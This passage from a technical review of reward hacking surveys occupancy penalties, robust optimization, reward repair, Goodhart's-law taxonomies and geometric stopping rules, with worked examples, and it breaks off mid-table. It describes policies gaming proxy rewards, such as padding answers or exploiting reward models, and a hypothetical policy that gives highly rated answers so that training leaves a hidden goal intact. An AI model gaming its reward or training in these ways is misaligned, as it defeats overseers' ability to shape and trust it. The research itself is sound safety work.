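In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimizing it without a penalty produced a lower true return than the reference policy did. In the traffic simulation, for instance, a self-driving car stopped on the on-ramp. Cars on the highway no longer had to make room for merging traffic, so average speed rose while the cars behind the stopped one waited indefinitely.

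An occupancy penalty is harder to compute than an action penalty. In Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the current policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output estimates the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the algorithm uses this estimate to calculate a penalty, which it subtracts from the proxy reward.

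They trained each combination of penalty and coefficient with five random seeds. The table gives the median true return for the coefficient they selected as best. Traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
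| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as action | Same as action | Not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The case for occupancy penalties is strongest in the diabetes simulation. Action penalties gave no improvement over the reference policy there, while the occupancy chi-squared penalty closed about 86% of the gap to the policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the same penalty closed only about 11% of the gap. A version based only on states did better in that simulation, and among the state-only penalties, KL (−10.24) beat chi-squared (−10.68).

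The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. The two were close in the traffic and diabetes simulations. The large difference in the tomato world is partly due to the choice of coefficient, since the occupancy KL penalty achieved a return of 7.32 in the full results. In the chatbot experiment, chi-squared's clearer advantage was reliability. When another language model compared the trained chatbots' answers with the reference policy's, the median win rate was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. Across the five seeds, the win rate ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% for chi-squared and from 11.9% to 53.8% for KL. The 11.9% came from a KL run that ended in reward hacking.

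Choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. In the traffic simulation, using a quarter of the best coefficient for the occupancy chi-squared penalty lowered the return from −1.15 to −54.35, almost as low as with no penalty. The best coefficients were smaller than the theorem's formula for λ would usually give. In the traffic, diabetes and tomato environments, they were about 0.2 σ̃, which matches the formula only if r is about 0.98. The experiments therefore support this type of penalty more than the guarantee.

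### How the verdict depends on the reference policy

Changing only the reference policy can change whether an outcome counts as reward hacking. The table shows this in the three-action problem for the policy that always takes c, which has a true return of 1.

| Reference probabilities of a, b, c | Correlation r | Reference policy's true return | Verdict on always taking c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.5 | 1.33 | Hacking |
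| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.6 | Not hacking |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | 2 | Not hacking, because the proxy doesn't qualify |

The last result is awkward. This reference policy is the best of the three, and maximizing the proxy yields half its true return, but the definition doesn't count that as hacking because the two rewards disagree about the only actions the reference policy takes. One defense is that a designer who had this behavior in mind would not have chosen this proxy, but that fails if the designer wrote the proxy with clumsier behavior in mind and only later applied it to a competent agent.

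Mediocre results also don't count as reward hacking under this definition, by design. With the reference policy in the second row, always taking c counts as a success, though it earns only a third of the best possible return. Laidlaw and colleagues chose this threshold because a designer whose optimized policy does worse than the reference policy might as well have used the latter. The threshold is demanding only if the reference policy is good. They prove that if the reference policy is nearly optimal, any policy with a positive bound is nearly optimal too.

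The condition on the proxy is also loose, since any positive correlation qualifies. A correlation of 0.01 is enough, though the bound is then almost useless. The value of r matters more than its sign, and a designer who can't obtain true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behavior has to guess r rather than calculate it.

### Optimizing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. They look for the policy whose lowest true return across all these rewards is as high as possible. Let g be the proxy improvement in standard deviations. The smallest true improvement consistent with r, again in standard deviations, is

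r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ²(μ ‖ μ₀) − g²)

Subtracting g² makes the penalty smaller than it would be with the chi-squared divergence alone. The correlation already determines how much true reward the policy gains by moving in the direction the proxy favors, so only movement in other directions is uncertain.

With three actions and r = 0.5, the true reward can only be (0, 3, 1) or (1, 0, 3), up to shifts and positive rescaling. Always taking b earns 3 under the first and 0 under the second. The policy with the best worst case takes b with probability 0.4 and c with probability 0.6, and earns 1.8 under both. The formula gives this policy's actual improvement, 0.37, while the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues gave 0.20.

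Liu and colleagues also study a version in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown weights. This restriction excludes implausible rewards, and the designer can see from the worst-case weights which features a policy neglects.

They trained policies in the same five environments with five seeds each. Their methods had better worst-case returns than ORPO and were competitive with it in true return. The methods maximize worst-case return, which partly explains the first result. In a broader test, they drew 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations. The general method had higher average returns and lower variance than ORPO over a wide range of correlations. The feature-based version did less well when the evaluation used features that were missing from training.

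Liu and colleagues also found that the discriminator in the original ORPO experiments had received too few training updates. Its estimates of the probability ratio were therefore poor, and policies still visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. The theorem gives no guarantee for such policies. More discriminator training reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case returns. In their own evaluation, Liu and colleagues excluded trajectories containing such pairs and reported separately how common the pairs were, so the worst-case figures don't include the least predictable behavior.

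Liu and colleagues' method still needs a value for the correlation r. For each environment, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return: 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for diabetes and 0.4 for the other two. This avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't measure the actual correlation. They acknowledge that when r is unknown, it is unclear which worst case is meaningful.

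### Repairing the proxy with feedback

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues change the proxy instead of penalizing the policy. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains a policy on the current proxy. A person then compares that policy's trajectories with the reference policy's, and the method uses these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the proxy before repeating the cycle. The method keeps the correction close to zero where the original proxy matches the person's preferences. Where it doesn't, the method favors lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising that of the preferred one, because many cases of reward hacking come from proxies that overvalue bad behavior.

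In the three-action problem, the policy trained on (0, 2, 3) takes c, and the uniform reference policy sometimes takes b. A person comparing b and c prefers b. Lowering the proxy reward of c from 3 to below 2 makes b optimal under the proxy, with a true return of 3. No penalty for deviating from the uniform policy could have singled out b, because c had the higher proxy reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's, so it isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the person compares every pair of trajectories without error and judges them by regret, that the repaired reward fits all of those comparisons, and that training finds the optimal policy.

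The experiments relaxed these assumptions. They covered the traffic, pandemic, diabetes and tomato environments with three seeds each, and a program, instead of people, generated noisy preferences from the true reward. Policies trained on the repaired proxies beat the reference policy in all four environments. They also beat policies trained on the unrepaired proxy with the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues, though that comparison is uneven because the penalties used no preference data. The method matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference policy was a randomly initialized network. In the diabetes simulation, however, training on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair process eventually lowered the true return again.

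## Four forms of Goodhart's law

Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, but this correlation can vanish once training changes the policy. Economists know such failures as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking its goal once people make it a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, formulated the law in July 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Central banks had set targets for the amount of money in the economy, relying on its past relationship with incomes and interest rates. In his account, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. He remarked that any pattern found in past data is likely to "collapse once pressure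 is placed upon it for control purposes".

The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities. Neither this wording nor Goodhart's original explains why the relationship between the measure and the goal fails. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, which Garrabrant first listed in a 2017 post, "Goodhart Taxonomy". They imagine a regulator who has a goal but can observe only a metric, and who selects the states of the world in which the metric exceeds a threshold. In reinforcement learning, the goal is the true reward R and the metric is the proxy reward R̃.

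### Regressional

In the regressional form, the proxy equals the true reward plus an unrelated error Z, so R̃ = R + Z. Selecting for a high proxy reward also selects for a high error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best. Similarly, if raters make random mistakes and a reward model learns some of them, the answer with the highest score is probably good but also overrated.

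If R and Z are independent and normally distributed, one can calculate by how much. Let k be the true reward's share of the proxy's variance:

k = Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(Z))

The quantity R − kR̃ has zero covariance with R̃, because Cov(R, R̃) and k · Var(R̃) both equal Var(R). For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the average of R − kR̃ is the same whatever value x the proxy takes. Rearranging gives

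E[R | R̃ = x] = E[R] + k · (x − E[R] − E[Z])

If the true reward R and the error Z have equal variances and means of 0, k is one half, so a proxy score of 4 predicts a true reward of 2. This also follows from symmetry, because R and Z have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average. If the error has three times the variance of the true reward, a score of 4 predicts a true reward of only 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies this formula to reward models and proves that it also holds approximately for errors that aren't normal, provided they stay within a narrow range.

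Because k is positive, a higher proxy reward predicts a higher true reward. Suppose both variances are 1 and a chatbot uses best-of-n sampling, which means it writes n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. With 100 answers, the returned answer has an average proxy reward of 3.55 and an average true reward of 1.77. With 10,000 answers, the averages are 5.45 and 2.72. In both cases, the average true reward is lower than the average proxy reward, and lower than the 2.51 or 3.85 that selecting on the true reward itself would give. But selecting harder still improves the answers, so optimization under the regressional form with normal errors is disappointing but not harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors can reverse this.

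Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional form "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest to beat, using Bayes' rule. The two claims are compatible. Bayes' rule converts each score into an expected true reward, as the formula above does. If all scores are equally noisy, this corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking of answers. If some scores are noisier than others, it can also improve the choice. For example, with a true-reward variance of 1, the expected true reward is 2 for a score of 4 with an error variance of 1, but 2.5 for a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.2.

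### Extremal

In the extremal form, the proxy tracks the goal under ordinary conditions, but extreme proxy values occur under different conditions. Height predicts basketball ability among ordinary players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In the first, the designer has fitted too simple a model. Suppose the true reward depends on some feature s of an answer as 10s − s², and all the training data have s between 0 and 1. The straight line 10s is off by at most 1 on these data. But if a policy raises s to 10, the proxy reward is 100 while the true reward is 0. The true reward is highest at s = 5, where it is 25.

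In the second version, the relationship itself changes at some threshold, so even a perfect fit below the threshold does not predict the change. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

If polite answers were usually better in a reward model's training data, the model may give its highest score to an answer that contains only compliments. This extremal form of Goodhart's law can make further optimization harmful, unlike the regressional form with normal errors. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It says the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply.

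### Causal

The causal form arises when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A basketball coach could increase players' measured height by giving them high heels, but they wouldn't play any better.

In a simple model, the goal and the metric each equal a shared cause X plus independent noise. If X and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected goal value given an observed metric of 2 is 1, because a high metric is evidence of a high X. Setting the metric to 2 directly leaves the expected goal value at 0. The regulator can therefore avoid the problem by choosing among existing cases instead of changing them.

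Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places to intervene:

- Changing the metric directly breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades.
- Changing an intermediate step between the goal and the metric can raise the metric without affecting the goal.
- Changing a shared cause can improve both, but it weakens the remaining relationship between them. If a teacher trains students in test-taking, their scores on two different tests may both rise, but one score then predicts the other less well.

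The regulator may have fully understood the original system. For example, a map of wind speeds may be accurate until someone uses it to decide where to build windmills, which slow the wind.

Suppose careful writers cite more sources and make fewer errors. A reward model trained on their answers may reward citations. A policy that learns to add citations would then get a higher score without becoming more accurate.

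### Adversarial

The adversarial form requires a second agent who has their own goal and acts knowing that the regulator will use the metric. For example, an aspiring basketball player who knows that scouts look for height may lie about their own height.

The agent can benefit from the regulator's selection without falsifying the metric. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's metric equals its goal plus an unrelated quantity X. As a simple case, suppose X and the agent's goal are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The agent first removes every state in which the two have opposite signs. This alone doesn't help the agent, whose goal is still +1 in half of the remaining states. But the regulator then selects states with a high metric, which tend to have X = +1, and the agent's goal is +1 in every remaining state where X = +1. Likewise, a rater who wants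 to promote a product could prefer every answer that mentions it. Training on the resulting reward model would then promote the product.

Manheim and Garrabrant link this case to Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator is used for decisions, the more people will corrupt it. They distinguish it from the cobra effect, in which the regulator creates the conflict by rewarding performance on the metric. In the story behind the name, which may not be true, British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

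Whether a policy in training counts as an adversary depends on which of these two cases is meant. Training on a proxy reward resembles the cobra bounty, since the designer rewards a metric and the policy comes to produce whatever is rewarded. Unlike the bounty hunters, who wanted money and knew what they were doing, a policy can learn to exploit a reward model without any goal of its own or any representation of the reward model, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. The first case requires an agent who anticipates the regulator's choice, so it excludes such a policy but would include one that deliberately gave highly rated answers so that training would leave some other goal intact.

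Gao and colleagues used the term "adversarial Goodhart" only for policies that actively manipulate the proxy. They didn't expect this from the GPT-3 series models in their experiments, but warned that their results might not hold for more capable models.

### A reward model that favors long answers

The four forms are hard to tell apart when a learned reward favors long answers, because all four could lead a policy to write answers that are too long. Gao and colleagues report seeing policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, and they use length to illustrate both the extremal and the causal form.

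| Form | Why the score and the quality diverge | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Raters' liking for length is an error unrelated to quality | Quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly |
| Extremal | Extra length helps only up to the lengths in the training data | Lengthening answers improves them within that range but not beyond it |
| Causal | Informative answers are both longer and better | Naturally long answers are better than short ones, but padded short answers are not |
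| Adversarial | The policy has another goal and pads its answers to secure a high score | The policy stops padding when it has reason to believe that the scorer ignores length |

The last test is weak because a policy that merely follows instructions might also stop. Several forms can operate together. For example, a policy may learn to pad its answers (causal Goodhart) until they are longer than any in the training data (extremal Goodhart).

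The optimization method also helps identify which form of Goodhart's law is at work. Best-of-n sampling chooses among answers generated by the original policy, so it selects without intervening, while reinforcement learning changes how the policy generates answers. Gao and colleagues tested both methods, using a large reward model in place of human judgment as the true reward, and found that the true reward rose at first and later fell under each. A habit of padding acquired during reinforcement learning can't explain the fall under best-of-n sampling.

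The regressional form with normal errors can't explain the decline either, since it never makes the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues think the extremal form is mainly responsible, though they acknowledge that errors with a different distribution could also produce a decline. They didn't run an experiment to distinguish the two explanations.

### Objections and uses

A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that the regressional form isn't Goodhart's law, because an imperfect measure that stays equally informative at high values is still a good measure. This is partly right. In the normal example with equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward predicts half a point of true reward at every level. But the correlation between the two falls from 0.71 overall to about 0.30 among the 1% of cases with the highest proxy scores, so the proxy is worse at distinguishing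 among those cases.

The post also objects that some of the forms are defined statistically while the adversarial one is defined by the presence of another agent, which makes it hard to show that the four don't overlap or that they cover every case. In a reply, Manheim argues that every failure involving several agents is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, "adversarial" identifies who causes the failure, not a separate statistical mechanism.

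A more serious objection is that Manheim and Garrabrant name causes of failure without predicting when a proxy will fail or how badly. Only the regressional form has a formula, and using it requires knowing the variance of the error. The definition of the extremal form doesn't specify where the relationship between the proxy and the true goal changes. A geometric account based on the polytope of policies can locate where the true reward may start to fall.

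Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model the adversarial case. A statistician fits a linear model to honest data and publishes it, as a lender might publish a credit-scoring rule. Future applicants then inflate their data to raise their scores. If a feature has weight β and inflating it by an amount a costs the applicant ca²/2, the applicant's net gain is βa − ca²/2, which is highest at a = β/c. The score is then too high by β²/c, so predicting the error requires knowing both the feature's weight and the cost of inflating it. With β = 2 and c = 4, each applicant inflates the feature by 0.5, which raises the score by 1 at a cost of 0.5.

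The statistician can therefore subtract 1 from every score and recover accurate predictions. Applicants continue to inflate their data, because anyone who stopped would get a score that is 1 too low. If the cost depends on the percentage by which they inflate a feature, the statistician has to reduce that feature's weight instead. Both corrections work only if the statistician knows the cost of manipulation and it is the same for everyone. To make a similar correction to a learned reward, a designer would have to know how easily the policy can raise each feature that increases the reward.

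The four forms are still useful for choosing a remedy. More accurate ratings reduce regressional error, keeping the policy close to familiar behavior guards against the extremal form, and experiments that change one feature at a time can expose a causal mistake. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of collecting new human feedback during training and periodically retraining the reward model on it. In their fitted curve for reinforcement learning, the coefficient β measures the decline that they attribute mostly to the extremal form. Dividing training into m rounds, while covering the same total distance d from the initial policy, adds β · d · log m to the final true reward but doesn't reduce the regressional loss. The calculation assumes that β stays the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues didn't test it with repeated rounds of feedback.

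## Why true reward can rise and then fall

Optimizing a proxy often raises the true return at first and lowers it later. Karwowski and colleagues explain this pattern with the polytope of policies, in which each point is the occupancy measure of a policy. The true return can rise while training moves the policy through the interior, then fall once the policy reaches the boundary and has to change direction.

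### The projected angle and steepest ascent

The projected angle θ is the angle between the true and proxy rewards after removing the parts that don't affect how policies rank. Multiplying each reward by the matrix I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A removes these parts, where A contains the coefficients of the balance equations that define the polytope. This takes too much computation when there are many states.

Steepest ascent changes the occupancy measure in whichever available direction raises the proxy return most per unit of distance. While the policy is in the interior, meaning that it gives every action some probability in every state, every direction within the polytope is available, so the path follows the projected proxy. Per unit of distance, the true return changes by cos θ times the length of the projected true reward, where θ is the angle between the two projected rewards. The true return therefore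 rises if θ is below 90 degrees. Because the two rewards are still a hackable pair, some changes near such a policy would raise the proxy return and lower the true return, but steepest ascent doesn't take them.

The path reaches the boundary when the policy's probability of taking some action in some state falls to zero. That probability can't fall any further, so the path bends and continues along the boundary in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. It may reach further boundaries and bend again. After each bend, the true return may keep rising or start to fall.

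Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one straight stretch of the path to the next. If a later stretch were steeper than the one before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier stretch. Because the polytope is convex, that line lies inside it, and steepest ascent would have taken it. The angle between the path and the proxy's direction therefore never shrinks, and it typically grows at each bend. They conclude that true return becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues.

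### The path in the three-action problem

In the three-action problem, the true rewards for a, b and c are (0, 3, 1), the proxy rewards are (0, 2, 3), and θ is 60 degrees. Steepest ascent from the uniform policy proceeds in two stages.

| Point on the path | Probabilities of a, b, c | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Bend | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
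| End | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The projected proxy is (−1.67, 0.33, 1.33), so the path first moves probability away from a, with one fifth going to b and the rest to c. Each unit of distance adds 2.16 to the proxy return and 1.08 to the true return. At the bend, the probability of a reaches zero. After that, the proxy return can rise only if probability moves from b to c. Each unit of distance in that direction raises the proxy return by 0.71 and lowers the true return by 1.41.

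Whether a bend in the path can lower the true return depends on the angle at which the path meets the boundary. Here the projected proxy is 19 degrees from the perpendicular to the edge between b and c, so the true return can fall along that edge only if θ is larger than 19 degrees. But a larger θ doesn't guarantee a fall. The reward (1, 0, 3) is also 60 degrees from the proxy, though on the other side. If that were the true reward, the true return would rise along the edge from 1.8 to 3.

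A small change in the proxy can therefore greatly change the final true return. Suppose the designer's proxy is a mixture of the two original rewards, (0, 3 − t, 1 + 2t), with t between 0 and 1. As t increases, the angle to the true reward grows from 0 to 60 degrees. Up to about 41 degrees, the path turns toward b at the edge and ends with a true return of 3, but beyond that it turns toward c and ends with a true return of 1.

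Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the same jump in an environment with two states and two actions, where the polytope can also be drawn in two dimensions. They train on two proxies, one of which lies halfway between the true reward and the other proxy. The true return rises and then falls for the more distant proxy, because the corner that maximizes that proxy does not maximize the true reward. Their text describes the halfway proxy as the more distant one, but the reward tables show that it is closer.

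### A rule for when to stop

A designer who sees only the proxy can't tell whether the true reward is (0, 3, 1) or (1, 0, 3). But with an upper bound θ on the angle, the designer can tell when a change of policy might do harm. Let L be the length of the projected proxy, and let π and π′ be two policies with occupancy measures μ and μ′. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some reward within θ of the proxy ranks π above π′ if and only if

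( J(π′, R̃) − J(π, R̃) ) / ‖μ′ − μ‖ < L · sin θ

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance, which equals L · cos α, where α is the angle between the policy change and the projected proxy. A true reward within θ of the proxy can be at an angle of up to α + θ to the policy change. If α + θ is more than 90 degrees, or equivalently cos α < sin θ, the change lowers the return under a true reward at that angle.

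The rule is to stop before the first step whose proxy gain per unit of distance falls below L · sin θ. No earlier step lowers the return under any reward within θ of the proxy. If the gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, as in steepest ascent, the stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any policy on the path. The worst case is taken over all rewards within θ of the proxy that have the same projected length.

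In the three-action problem, L is 2.16 and the threshold is 2.16 × sin 60°, or 1.87. The first stretch gains 2.16 per unit of distance, so training continues to the bend. The next stretch would gain only 0.71 per unit, so training stops at the bend, where the true return is 1.8. The loop condition in the paper's pseudocode appears to be reversed. As written, the loop continues only while the gain is at or below the threshold, so here it would stop at the uniform policy.

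This caution lowers the return if the true reward is (1, 0, 3). The rule stops at the same policy, with a return of 1.8, although continuing to c would have given 3. Karwowski and colleagues write that going past the stopping point would almost surely lower the return of exactly one candidate reward while raising most others. That description fits a path that turns gradually. At a sharp bend, continuing can lower the return of more candidates. In this example, it would do so for about a third of the reward directions within 60 degrees of the proxy.

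They also bound the regret of the policies that steepest ascent reaches. For rewards of length 1, regret is at most the diameter of the polytope minus cos θ times the distance from the starting policy. In the three-action problem, true returns range only from 0 to 3, and the bound at the bend is 2.59, while the actual regret there is 1.2. The proof also assumes that true return rises by cos θ per unit of distance, which is guaranteed only on the first stretch, inside the polytope.

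A second method searches the whole polytope for the policy with the best worst case. It maximizes the proxy return minus a penalty on the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the projected proxy. The penalty is proportional to tan θ, so it grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees. In the three-action problem, this method also selects the policy at the bend. The robust method of Liu and colleagues selects the same policy, because in a one-step problem with a uniform reference policy, the correlation between the rewards is the cosine of the projected angle.

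Instead of stopping, an optimizer can ask for more information. Karwowski and colleagues describe an algorithm that requests a more accurate proxy whenever the current one might lead to harm. They prove that it reaches the best policy under the true reward after finitely many requests, provided the proxies come arbitrarily close to the true reward and each has a valid bound on its angle with the true reward. At the bend in the three-action problem, learning that b is better than c would be enough to send the path to b.

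### How often the true return fell

To estimate how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments:

- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, where the agent moves between cells and an episode ends in either of two opposite corners;
- grids with a cliff along the bottom row, where an agent beside the cliff may slip and fall;
- environments with 2 to 512 states and random transitions;
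- trees in which each action leads down a branch, and half of the leaves return the agent to the root.

In each environment, two reward functions were drawn at random, and one served as the true reward. Each run used ten proxies, which were mixtures of the two functions and ranged from close to the true reward to far from it.

The researchers increased optimization strength in two ways. One method finds the optimal policy for the proxy reward plus α times the entropy of the policy's action choices. The other chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the highest proxy return available after that action. In both, lowering α moves the policy from nearly uniform to nearly optimal for the proxy. The researchers rescaled true returns to run from 0 to 1 and measured the drop from the highest true return reached as α decreased to the final one.

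The true return dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, counting drops of any size, though small drops were much more common than large ones. In further tests on random environments, the drop grew with the angle between the rewards, as expected from the geometry, but the correlation was only 0.29. The true return also tended to peak later for closer proxies. As the agent gave more weight to future rewards, the fitted average drop rose slightly, from about 0.3% of the range of true returns at γ near 0 to about 1% at γ near 1. The number of states made no clear difference.

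The stopping rule prevented a drop in true return in every case, but it lost a lot of true return compared with full optimization. The table shows these losses for the entropy method. The other method gave similar figures.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Ordinary grid | 29% | 21% | 21% |
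| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

Much of this loss was unavoidable. In about 81% of cases the true return never dropped, so stopping early could not have helped. Even when there was a drop, stopping early often lost more than it saved. On a line fitted to the cases with a drop, the average loss is 39% for the smallest drops and reaches zero only for drops of about 21% of the range. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method when avoiding a drop matters more than performance. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

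### Knowing the angle

In the experiments, both rewards were known, so the angle between them could be calculated. A designer would have to estimate it, for instance by asking experts to evaluate a sample of cases. If the estimate is too high, training stops too early, and if it is too low, the true return can fall as far as it would have without the rule.

A commenter on a forum post by Karwowski and colleagues objects that Goodhart's law concerns generalization rather than approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true utility everywhere, maximizing it loses at most 2ε of true utility. In classic failures such as the cobra bounty, the measure stopped approximating the goal at all. The commenter argues that bounding the angle between the proxy and the true reward assumes such failures don't happen.

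Such a breakdown can happen even when the angle is small. Suppose an agent chooses once among 10,000 actions, half with a true reward of 1 and half with a true reward of −1. The proxy is correct except that it assigns 2 to one of the bad actions. The angle between the rewards is less than 2 degrees, yet maximizing the proxy selects that bad action and gives the lowest possible true return. The stopping rule prevents this if it uses the correct angle. Steepest ascent from the uniform policy first reduces the probability of the other bad actions to zero, which brings the true return to about 0.999. Continuing would raise the proxy return by only about 1 per unit of distance, below the threshold of about 3, so training stops.

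The objection applies more strongly to estimates of the angle. A designer who checked 100 of these actions at random would have a 99% chance of missing the one error. If the designer missed it, the estimated angle would be zero, and the rule would let training continue until it reached the bad action.

The angle θ also depends on how the designer lists the actions. Splitting action a in the three-action problem into two identical actions reduces θ from 60 to 51 degrees, although the available outcomes are the same. Euclidean distance treats every entry of the occupancy measure equally, so duplicating an action gives it more weight.

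### Random rewards and real optimizers

The 19.3% figure depends on how Karwowski and colleagues generated the rewards. Another reader of the forum post calls uniformly random reward functions an "extremely dubious assumption", since two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. Mixing the rewards gave a wider range of angles, but the mixtures still don't resemble the proxies that designers write or learn from data. The experiments show that the pattern occurs in many kinds of environment, but they can't show how often it occurs in practice.

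Actual training algorithms also follow different paths. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) studies a family of algorithms that adjust each training step to the geometry of the policy space. It shows that, in the idealized case of continuous training with a separate parameter for every state and action, these algorithms follow a steepest path through the polytope, but with a different measure of distance. For one common version, *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024) identifies this as the Fisher-Rao measure, under which a given change in probability is larger when the original probability is small. According to *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the optimal policies under an entropy bonus also trace a path of this general kind as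 the bonus shrinks.

The difference matters even in the three-action problem, where both methods from the experiments choose actions with probability proportional to exp(R̃/α). As α falls, the policy curves toward c without reaching the boundary on the way. The true return peaks at 1.54, when the probabilities of a, b and c are about 0.10, 0.32 and 0.58, and then declines to 1, even though the path has no sharp bend. Along this path, the true return rises exactly as long as the two rewards are positively correlated under the current policy. Both rewards rank a lowest, but they rank b and c in opposite orders. As a becomes rare, the correlation depends more on b and c and turns negative.

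The stopping rule still works on the curved path. If training proceeds in small steps and θ is 60 degrees, the rule stops training at the peak of 1.54. On paths where the proxy gain per unit of distance sometimes increases, the rule may stop training too early, but it still prevents a drop in true reward if the bound on the angle is correct.

Applying the rule requires the occupancy measure. Designers can estimate it by running the policy many times, but the estimates may be noisy and resource-intensive. Liu and colleagues use a discriminator's estimates instead. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, their algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer improve the worst case.

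A reader of the forum post points out that reinforcement learning for language models is even further from steepest ascent through a polytope. The geometric result therefore doesn't establish that true reward will fall when language models are trained, and the curves researchers have measured for them need separate analysis.

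## Strength of selection and the tails of the error

The geometric account of how true reward rises and falls depends on the shape of the environment, but a simpler model leaves the environment out. It treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, R̃ = R + Z, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and describes how the average true reward changes as selection for a high proxy reward becomes stricter. Independent normal errors only slow the rise in true reward. Other errors can stop or reverse it, depending on how often they take extreme values and whether bad outputs have the largest errors.

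### Three models of optimization strength

The simplest model of selection keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and a higher threshold means stronger optimization. If a fraction α of outputs passes, each becomes 1/α times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/α).

In best-of-n sampling, strength is the number of outputs n. Its KL divergence is at most

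log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the bound for n = 1,000 is about 5.9 nats. Earlier papers gave this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when the policy rarely produces the same output twice, as with long texts. If there are only two equally likely outputs, best-of-n approaches always choosing the better one as n grows. The true divergence then never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

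The third model is the usual one for chatbot training. The algorithm maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. Under the best policy, the probability of each output y is proportional to its reference probability times exp(R̃(y)/β).

The table compares the three models at the same KL divergence, 5.9 nats, when R and Z are independent standard normal variables.

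| Model | Setting | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
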